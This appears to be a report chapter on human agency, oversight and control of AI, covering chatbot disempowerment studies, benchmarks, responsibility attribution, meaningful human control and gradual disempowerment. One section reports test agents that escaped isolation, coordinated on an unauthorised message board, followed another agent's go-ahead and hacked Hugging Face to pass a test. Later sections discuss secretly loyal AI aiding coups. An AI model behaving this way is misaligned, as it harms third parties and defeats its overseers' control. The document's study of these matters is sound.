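In the third experiment, a human expert or an algorithm would pick a dating partner with 75% or 95% accuracy, and again either left the final decision to the person or didn't. This time, preference for the algorithm rose from 2.66 to 4.36 when people kept the final say, and from 2.89 to 4.19 when accuracy was higher. People also slightly preferred the human expert overall, which they had not done with investments.

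Schaap and colleagues conclude that people trade off control against benefits, and that the trade-off depends on the context. That seems right, but we can't tell from the experiments how much more people value control in love than in money, because a sevenfold difference in profit is hard to compare with a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95%. The stakes were also small in the experiment with real money. The better option offered only 18 pence more than the worse one, and the most anyone could lose was a pound they had just been given. People who let a machine invest that pound may feel differently about their pensions.

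*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) compared AI systems that advised people in negotiations, coached them or negotiated for them, all using the same underlying model. Letting the AI negotiate worked best. It benefited the other parties too, although the evidence that it benefited the people who chose it was only suggestive. Zhu et al. think people are reluctant to delegate because they dislike giving up the decision. They also warn that delegation may achieve these short-term gains by suppressing the social feedback that sustains cooperation over longer periods. If so, the reluctance may be partly reasonable.

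People exercise agency when they choose to delegate. Schaap and colleagues use "decisional agency" to mean control over a particular decision and how someone carries it out, which is narrower than agency as defined here. An investor who compares two options and picks the automatic one has formed an aim and acted on it. She would lose agency in the wider sense if habitually delegating left her less able to form aims, but one can't tell that from a single choice.

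### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team had AI models read and classify the conversations to protect people's privacy.

Their idea of disempowerment differs from the usual one, which is a loss of ability. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. For example, someone short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment about a plan to clear a forest, and she sends the draft even though it misstates her view. She is disempowered in this sense, although she could still have written her own comment. Deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself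 under this definition, because a patient who follows her doctor's advice may be acting entirely on her own values.

A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but above 0.01%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

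In some of these conversations, people asked the chatbot for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner. A few later regretted it, and some wrote "It wasn't me" after sending a message that the chatbot had drafted. The classifiers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Most of those who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

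These rates are probably too low, because the researchers saw one conversation at a time and many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot. But the classifiers also made mistakes. Their ratings were usually within one step of a human rater's on a four-step scale, so they could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". Other chatbots, with different users, may have quite different rates. Even a low rate can affect many people, since 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000 conversations.

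The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but those in which users had acted against their values got less. The method partly explains this difference, since regret was one of the signs that the classifiers looked for. But the difference also suggests that people can spot a message that doesn't sound like them more easily than a false belief. A company that trained its chatbot to win approval might therefore make the problem worse without its users complaining.

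The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the increase came from newer models, people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a change in who left ratings.

### Do assistants support their users' agency?

Another approach is to give assistants standard requests and score the replies. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *HumanAgencyBench* with 25 models, the newest from 2025. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future wilfully by acting in one's environment. They drew on theories of agency to derive six kinds of behaviour that should support it, and used an AI model to write 500 requests for each. Another model scored the replies by deducting points for faults.

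| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the user's values | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
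| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes that the assistant become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for respecting unusual values. General progress in AI did not reliably improve the behaviours tested, and scores could change quickly between versions. Scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% in Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% in Claude 4 models. Scores for asking clarifying questions rose from under 10% in twelve older models to between 62% and 81% in the newest.

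A high score may not mean more agency for the user, especially in important decisions. A woman who has thought for months about leaving her job might ask an assistant to choose for her because she wants to stop deliberating. An assistant that refuses scores well but frustrates an aim she has formed and acted on. Sturgeon and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody should rely on a chatbot for such a decision after a single message, because they would no longer be the real source of their actions. This is a good reason for the assistant to ask what she wants from her work, but a weaker reason to withhold an opinion. In practice, most models hesitated and then recommended something.

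The learning test is less controversial because the simulated students ask the assistant not to give the answer. A typical reply explained the method but then gave the answer anyway, which did not support the student's aim or follow her instructions.

The scores also depend on the judge. When 468 people rated some of the replies, they often disagreed with one another, and the AI judge agreed with their average better than a typical person did. The judge is therefore fairly representative, though the average could still be wrong. More importantly, the benchmark measures only what assistants write, not how it affects the people who read it. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials to measure those effects, and advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

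### Is the machine an agent too?

When an assistant books a flight, it isn't obvious whether the assistant acted or was only the traveller's means of acting. On a thin account of agency, goal-directed behaviour is enough to make something an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give one such account, describing AI agents as systems that can pursue increasingly complex goals in several domains with limited outside control. The booking assistant fits this description fairly well, because it compares routes, pays for a ticket and finds another flight when the airline cancels. A thermostat barely fits, because it has only one simple goal.

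Actor-network theory, as Bennett and colleagues describe it, goes further and treats agency as an effect of relations among people and things. Agency in this sense does not require intentions, so the airline's booking form would have a share in it too.

More demanding accounts require an agent to have aims of its own. Sturgeon and colleagues draw on one by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in which an agent must be distinct from its environment, be the main driver of its interaction with that environment, and act on some norm or value of its own. A person whose arm jerks in a spasm of Parkinson's disease has not acted, because nothing she values drove the movement. The booking assistant may not meet the last condition, because the traveller gave it the goal and its makers trained it to be helpful.

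But people also get many of their values from parents and teachers, so the outside origin of an aim can't settle whose it is. A more useful test may be what happens when somebody withdraws the goal. If the wedding is off and the assistant stops searching as soon as the traveller tells it to, the aim was hers. If it keeps booking flights against her instructions, the case for an aim of its own is stronger, although a software fault could produce the same behaviour. The working definition of agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them, so whether the assistant has agency depends largely on whether choosing the means to someone else's end counts as forming an aim.

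Having an aim of its own wouldn't by itself make the assistant responsible for what it does. A fox hunts for its own ends, but people don't hold it responsible for killing. Accounts that tie agency to responsibility usually also require an agent to understand reasons for and against its actions and to be able to answer for them.

Suppose the assistant, told to keep costs down, enters a false age to get a youth discount. On a thin account of agency, the assistant did this, and who is responsible is a separate question. On a demanding account, only people acted: the traveller, who gave a loose instruction, and the makers, who built a system that would interpret it this way. The thin account helps an engineer find where the false age came from, while the demanding account makes it harder to end the inquiry with "the AI did it". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one can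 say that the assistant acted and still hold only people responsible, much as an owner may have to pay when their dog bites someone.

Zhang and colleagues take a middle position. They attribute intentional agency to people and "apparent" agency to machines, meaning the capacities to think and act that users seem to see in them. This distinction suits research on how people experience their tools, but it doesn't settle who entered the false age. The traveller's own agency doesn't depend on the answer either. An assistant that is only a tool could lead her to stop forming her own plans, while a good human travel agent, who is certainly an agent, could help her form better ones.

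### Whom do people hold responsible?

People who judge an accident have to decide who caused it, and courts often rely on the same common sense. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado gave British and American adults short stories in which a person and an AI system were both involved in hacking bank accounts. Readers rated how much each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100. In some stories one ordered the other to hack, while in others one asked the other only to make money and the other chose to hack.

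| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Rating of the person | Rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Person | AI | 82 | 62 |
| Make money by hacking | AI | Person | 84 | 56 |
| Make money | Person | AI | 51 | 80 |
| Make money | AI | Person | 93 | 27 |

When the instruction specified the hacking, readers held the person more responsible than the AI, whether the person gave the instruction or carried it out. This differs from an earlier study in which both parties were human and people tended to pick the one who carried out the act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers saw the AI as less free to refuse. When the hacker had chosen the method, readers mainly blamed the hacker, but they rated a human hacker higher than an AI one. In a further story the AI chose the goal as well as the method, and its rating hardly changed (78). Choosing the method seems to have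 been enough for readers to treat the AI as the main cause.

The user's responsibility rating fell from 82 to 51 when the AI chose the method, which is reasonable, since she had asked only for money. Other changes are harder to justify. Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, or ignored their results to release the system sooner. Readers then held the user less responsible, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but her rating fell from 51 to 25.

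That last comparison is between groups recruited for different experiments, and all the stories were about bank hacking. Still, if the effect is real, a company could make its customers seem less responsible for what its product does just by describing the product as several components.

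## When does human oversight of an AI system amount to control?

A company can draw blame away from its AI system by having a person approve what the system does. Developers and officials call this keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase can mean that the person has the authority to decide, information about what the system is doing, a working means to intervene, or enough time and skill to use that means. People often have one of these without the others. Authority is the easiest to provide, since it takes only a line in a job description.

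Nobody can control a system without information, a means to intervene, and the time and skill to act. Authority isn't strictly necessary, as the case of the former engineer with a working password suggests.

### A clerk with 200 decisions a day

In a hypothetical city benefits office, a program reads each application for housing support and recommends granting or refusing it, but no decision takes effect until a clerk confirms it. The clerk gets 200 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours, so she has 135 seconds for each. A proper check, which includes reading the bank statements and calling the landlord, takes 20 minutes. The program is wrong in 5% of cases, or ten a day.

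By law, every decision is hers. But if she spent the whole day on proper checks, she would finish only 22 files and have to approve the other 178 unread or leave them for the next day. If she picked the 22 at random, she would find about one of the ten errors.

The overseer can control the outcome of an individual case. If an applicant phones in distress, she can open the file, find the mistake and reverse the refusal. But she doesn't control how many wrong decisions the office makes, because nothing she can do in a day would reliably reduce ten errors to two.

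Better information would help her. Suppose the program marked the 20 files it was least sure of, and half of the errors were among them. With the same authority and hours, she could check those files properly and catch five errors instead of one. A better way to intervene might help too. If a rejection requires a page of justification and an approval takes one click, she will probably reject fewer recommendations than she should. And if the program repeats its recommendation at the next monthly review, her correction lasts only a month. A more senior job title would not solve any of these problems.

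Her manager never decides a case but may have more control over the error rate than she does, since he can cut the caseload or withdraw the program. He would first have to know the rate, which he can learn only if somebody properly checks a sample of files.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) borrows Weber's distinction between the formal right to give a command and the probability that others will obey it. A benefits office's rules may give a clerk the right to stop a refusal letter, for example, while its software sends the letter whether or not she has objected. Shariff proposes a score for the gap between formal and actual authority, but has not yet tested it. The paper's more useful suggestion is that AI agents shift an organisation's power towards whoever sets the agents' objectives and permissions, rather than removing it. In the benefits office, that could be the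 contractor who decided what makes an application suspicious.

But when a newspaper discovers a wrongful eviction, it will find the clerk's name on the letter. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. Many scholars and policymakers agreed that weapons should be under such control before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argued that having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she may not know what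 the light means or have any other option.

Their theory adapts an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house, so his way of deciding doesn't respond well enough to a reason he recognises. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

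Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into two conditions for a technical system, called tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. It must do so in hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. They give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without mistakes. The program looked for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

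The tracking condition therefore excludes systems that get good results for the wrong reasons. The benefits program might be right 95% of the time because it refuses people from a district where fraud used to be common. It would refuse an honest applicant who moved there, although nothing about her claim had changed.

The reasons can come from people other than the system's user. A self-driving car should respond to the traffic laws that legislators made, even if its passenger is in a hurry. Engineers can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might meet the condition on a road where it has its own lane.

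The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Philosophers often illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, who can't steer properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. With technical systems, responsibility may trace back to a designer, an inspector or a manager instead of the operator.

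A system can fail this condition even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineers who built the benefits program know that it misreads the income of self-employed people, but assume that the clerk will deal with that. The clerk knows that she answers for the decisions, but thinks the program is reliable. The condition requires someone who understands both the program's limits and their own responsibility for its decisions, and here nobody does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do.

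Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The two conditions allow a weapon to attack without such a decision and still be under meaningful human control, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that the weapons and commanders of 2018 were ready for this. The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it if it does what she wants, even though she is committing a war crime.

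### Whose reasons, and who can know them?

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) sets out to clear up an ambiguity in this work. The word "reasons" does need clarifying, because it can mean either the considerations that actually move people or those that ought to. The unlawful attack tracks the commander's actual reasons but not the reasons she should have had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the attack as a case of tracking, yet they also say that which reasons are relevant is a moral question. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition and agree on every fact about a system, but still disagree about whether the system meets the condition.

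A deeper difficulty is that designers can't list in advance everything that will turn out to matter. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, raises this objection to tracking and a related one to tracing. In 2018 a court found a man guilty of eavesdropping on his estranged wife through the microphone of a wall-mounted tablet, which the couple had used to control their heating and lights. He was clearly responsible. It is less clear whether we should also trace responsibility to the people who left a microphone in a heating control and perhaps never thought of this use. Kuilman argues that facts about who caused or knew what can't settle such cases, because nobody thought to ask about some of the consequences, and that we also need norms about who ought to have asked.

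Kuilman's other main concern is entrenchment, the later half of Collingridge's dilemma. A technology becomes harder to change with each new system that builds on it. Suppose the city has used the benefits program for five years. It has let go the caseworkers who did the 20-minute checks, the tax office has begun to use the program's scores, and landlords ask to see them. The clerk's "reject" button works as well as it did on the first day, so the oversight of each decision looks the same. But the city can hardly do without the program, so it has lost control over whether to use it.

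Kuilman suggests making systems replaceable, limiting how many people may use each one, and letting the people a system affects contest it throughout its life. A cap on users would slow entrenchment, but a company that earns money from each user would have little reason to accept one, so a public authority would probably have to impose it.

As with the video app's ranking, "human control" need not mean control by the person in front of the system. The clerk might have no influence at all over a program that met both conditions. (Who benefits when developers hold the control is a further question.)

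Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, emphasize intervention. For them, meaningful human control combines understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, though they note that the term has no universally accepted definition. If a doctor disputes a program's diagnosis, she must be able to change it, and her version must take effect. A system that sends refusal letters at midnight, before anyone can change the decisions, would not meet this requirement.

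They also match people's authority to the risk. An AI system may handle data entry by itself, and it may moderate content or suggest purchases under human supervision. In surgery or the use of weapons, it may only assist, and a person must make the final decision. This allocation is reasonable, but the clerk already has the final decision. A large platform moderates so many posts that its staff can supervise only a sample, so the sampling may matter more than anyone's right to overrule the program.

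### Do overseers catch errors?

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do what these policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and knowing when to overrule it. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to their operators. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and that the public should be able to review that evidence.

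Later experiments support much of his first point. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the result. But the trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient could have ordered another test.

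Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily "automation bias". Emely Rosbach and colleagues studied it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The experts gave up a correct judgement for bad advice about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the effects worse. The advice still improved their accuracy overall.

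That last finding shows why the overseer's purpose matters. Suppose the clerk would make 15 mistakes in 100 cases by herself, the program would make five, and the two together would make four. The city has good reason to use the program. But if she adds no mistakes of her own, she catches only one of the program's five, so calling her a reliable safeguard would be misleading.

A high number of rejections also doesn't prove that an overseer is doing well. Suppose ten of 200 daily recommendations are wrong, and the clerk overturns 20 recommendations, including five of the wrong ones. She has caught half of the errors, but she has also turned 15 correct decisions into incorrect ones, so the office makes 20 mistakes a day instead of ten. To judge her oversight, the city would need to know both how many errors she catches and how many she introduces.

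An AI agent's work is harder to review than a recommendation, because an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead. This may be a better use of their attention, but the data don't measure how many problems they missed.

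Overseers may also lose the skills they need, or never acquire them. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The quiz tested reading and debugging code, which they would have to do to check an agent's work, but it didn't test supervising an agent. People who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations scored higher than those who let it write the code.

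### What Article 14 secures

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits, so the clerk's program would normally count. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 adds duties for the system's user, here the city.

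| What an overseer needs | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The city must give overseers the necessary authority, and they must be able to disregard or reverse an output | Whether managers discourage them from doing so |
| Information | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | How much explanation is enough |
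| A means to intervene | They must be able to stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar | Whether the office can function once they have stopped it |
| Time and skill | The city must choose people with the necessary competence and training, and support them | How long they get for each case, and how many errors they must catch |

The act is most specific about information and the means to intervene. It also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that trained people can still follow bad advice. The act sets no minimum time for a decision, so the city could train the clerk, explain the program to her, give her a working "reject" button and still send her 200 files a day. A regulator might argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a program in 135 seconds per case, and the article's wording gives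 that argument some support. Until a regulator or court accepts it, the city can cite the training, the explanation and the button as evidence that it has complied.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the act also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. If each person misses half of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss a quarter. But if both trust the same confidence score, they will tend to miss the same false matches, so the second person adds little.

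The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The act generally exempts testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have governed the tests that went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### When test agents left their test

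In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity problems in isolated environments, without internet access and mostly without contact with one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. In August, it published a technical report on the incident with enough detail to reconstruct what its staff knew and when.

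| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Explored the research network | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service that they had taken over | Staff took the service offline and closed the gaps they had found |
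| 7–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Staff had restarted the tests on 7 July and did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained wide access to part of OpenAI's own network | An alert led staff to the agents, and they connected them to Hugging Face and began to contain them |

OpenAI never lost its authority over the agents or its ability to stop them. When staff took the shared service offline on 5 July, it stayed offline until they rebuilt it. But OpenAI's goal was to run the tests while keeping the agents inside, which it could not do reliably. Staff closed the gaps they knew about, but the agents found another within a day of the restart. In Ashby's terms, the agents had more ways of getting out than the staff had responses.

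The company had plenty of information, including the agents' written reasoning, which later showed investigators much of what had happened. But one team saw agents exchanging messages in May, and a different group dealt with the July outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the significance of those messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response. The person able to stop an AI system may therefore lack information that others in the company have.

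The decision of 27 June was more a failure of judgement than of information, since staff had investigated the alert and traced it to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. But the test was meant to make agents attack software, so the staff on duty would have expected suspicious activity, and they could not have stopped every test that showed it without halting nearly all their testing.

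They also had little time. Nine days passed between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and the first containment measures, but the agents needed less than four hours to find a way of cheating on the whole test, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. OpenAI also reports that the automatic safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company had a fast enough monitor but had not connected it. However, this is OpenAI's own claim, made in hindsight.

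### Whose reasons did the agents track?

The agents failed the tracking condition rather clearly. The people running the test wanted to measure what the models could do with the problems they had set, but the agents pursued a passing result. One wrote of its plan, "This is arguably unauthorized", but went ahead. The remark doesn't prove that the model understood anything, but its behaviour resembles that of Fischer and Ravizza's agoraphobic, who recognises a reason and doesn't act on it. Another agent noted that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm and held back until a third posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. It was then receiving instructions from another agent rather than from the people who had set the test.

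Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents spent days attacking another company without improving their scores.

Tracing is harder to assess. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' part in the incident on 21 July, so outsiders knew which company to hold responsible. Inside the company, one team had seen what the agents were doing, and other people were responsible for responding. That looks like the gap between the programmers and the commanders, where nobody has both parts of the understanding. But the published accounts don't name individuals, and someone may have been in a position to understand both.

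Of the five dimensions of control that Nyholm lists, OpenAI kept one, the ability to stop the system. The agents did not behave as OpenAI wanted, and it did not understand or monitor them well enough, or intervene precisely enough, when it mattered.

### Who oversees the overseers?

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unauthorised shared message board. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

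Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's edition of the investigation gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May and the response on 19 and 20 July. The investigators could check OpenAI's account of what the agents did far better than its account of why people failed to stop them. They had information and skill, but they had little authority because OpenAI chose their subject, and they had no means of intervening.

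### What the pauses show

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks part of the training of models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI could still decide that a model should not run and then stop it, which is a real form of control. But they don't show whether anyone can control a model while it is running. To find that out, the company would have to restart its tests under the new safeguards, vary the conditions, and see whether the agents stayed contained without someone shutting them down. OpenAI has promised stricter isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central team for incidents. These measures address the failures of June and July fairly directly, but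 staff also thought they had closed the gaps when they restarted in July, which is a reason to wait for results.

The company also decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. The system it paused was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release, so no hospital or benefits office depended on it. If Kuilman is right about entrenchment, this was about as easy as stopping an advanced AI system will ever be. A city that had dismissed its caseworkers would find it much harder to switch off the clerk's program, even if the program's "stop" button worked perfectly.

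## Could people lose power while every AI system obeys its operator?

Even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, there might be no one who controlled what the systems did together, and most people might not operate a system that mattered. An operator here is whoever sets a system's goals, such as a company or a ministry. Traffic raises similar problems. In a traffic jam, every car obeys its driver, but no driver controls how long the journey takes. People without a car breathe the fumes but don't control any of the traffic.

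Hipólito and Podosky (2025) argue in *Beyond control* that AI remains subject to human control, and that alarm about runaway machines obscures who controls them and whether the controllers' motives suit the public. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to accept that every system remains under human control. But the question of who controls AI would remain even if such failures never happened again.

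People could lose power to a small group that uses obedient AI systems to seize it. They could also lose it without anyone seizing it, if institutions gradually stopped needing people.

### A coup that needs fewer people

A president who wants to cancel an election and stay in office needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to carry out his orders. Any of them can refuse or warn others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks a revolt.

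A coup that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 99% chance of going along with it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them go along is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If machines do most of the work and the coup needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82%. The true figures would be less extreme, because real soldiers watch one another before deciding and a coup can survive some refusals.

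In 2025 Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argued that advanced AI could remove this protection. They assume that AI systems will become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists. These systems may be loyal to one person, either openly, because a head of state has ordered it, or secretly, because someone has built it in. A few people may also have exclusive access to the most capable systems. One person or a small group could then seize power without the cooperation that earlier plotters needed.

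Obedience makes this danger worse. A soldier who refuses an unlawful order protects the public, and a machine that follows every order does not.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the group would have much better AI systems than everyone else. If the courts, the opposition and rival companies had comparable systems, they might detect the plot and resist it. The plotters would also need machines that could both plan the capture of a building and physically hold it. And they would have to trust those machines, because a system with its own aims might keep the power it had helped them take.

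Davidson and his colleagues propose sharing capable systems among several institutions, checking for hidden loyalties, and training systems to refuse to help with a coup. If every copy had this training, all of them could refuse at once, whereas a soldier who refuses withdraws only his own help. But anyone who can retrain the systems can remove the refusal, so it protects the public only if outsiders can check that it is still there.

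### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about a loss of power that nobody plans. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The institutions also serve people because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

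For example, a woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to labour. If AI did her work and theirs for less, she would lose her wage, and the coffee business would have less reason to cater to people like her. A strike would also achieve little if the employer no longer needed the strikers.

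States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that taxes AI companies with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Because such a state doesn't depend on taxing its citizens, it can give them less attention and use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that relied on AI profits might do the same, even if it continued to hold elections.

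They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to run out of them or lose out to healthier communities. If AI systems could write its books, spread them and keep it alive, it could harm people for longer.

They also argue that where institutions already reward a harmful goal, AI would pursue it more effectively than people do, and that losses in one area would spread to others. A company that had replaced its staff with AI could spend some of its profits on lobbying against rules that protect jobs. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government paid every citizen an income from taxes on AI, nobody would need to go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer depend on them.

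In the last step, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from $100 billion to $1,000 billion while household spending doubles from $70 billion to $140 billion. People can buy twice as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, so they have much less influence over what the economy produces. Their disempowerment would become absolute if machines outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford food or housing.

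People could lose power even if every AI system obeys its operator. A company tells its system to cut costs, a ministry tells its system to collect taxes, and both get what they asked for.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The hardest step to defend is the one from most people losing power to everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to owners of capital, and obedient systems could invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, they might have to spend nearly everything on the computers they ran on, and governments could tax the rest. Wealth would then be concentrated among a few people rather than held by AI systems.

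The notes make the same objection about politics. A fairly small number of people run the leading countries and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would tell them that they were about to lose power, and the group is small enough to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that, if AI systems did what people intended, a future in which everyone lost power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

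A defender of the gradual argument can reply that an owner may have little say over what she owns. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. A shareholder could end up in a similar position if AI systems ran her companies under laws too complex for her to understand. However, the history of English kings is better evidence that people take power from rulers than that rulers lose it unnoticed. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and Parliament had him executed, and James II later fled during a revolution.

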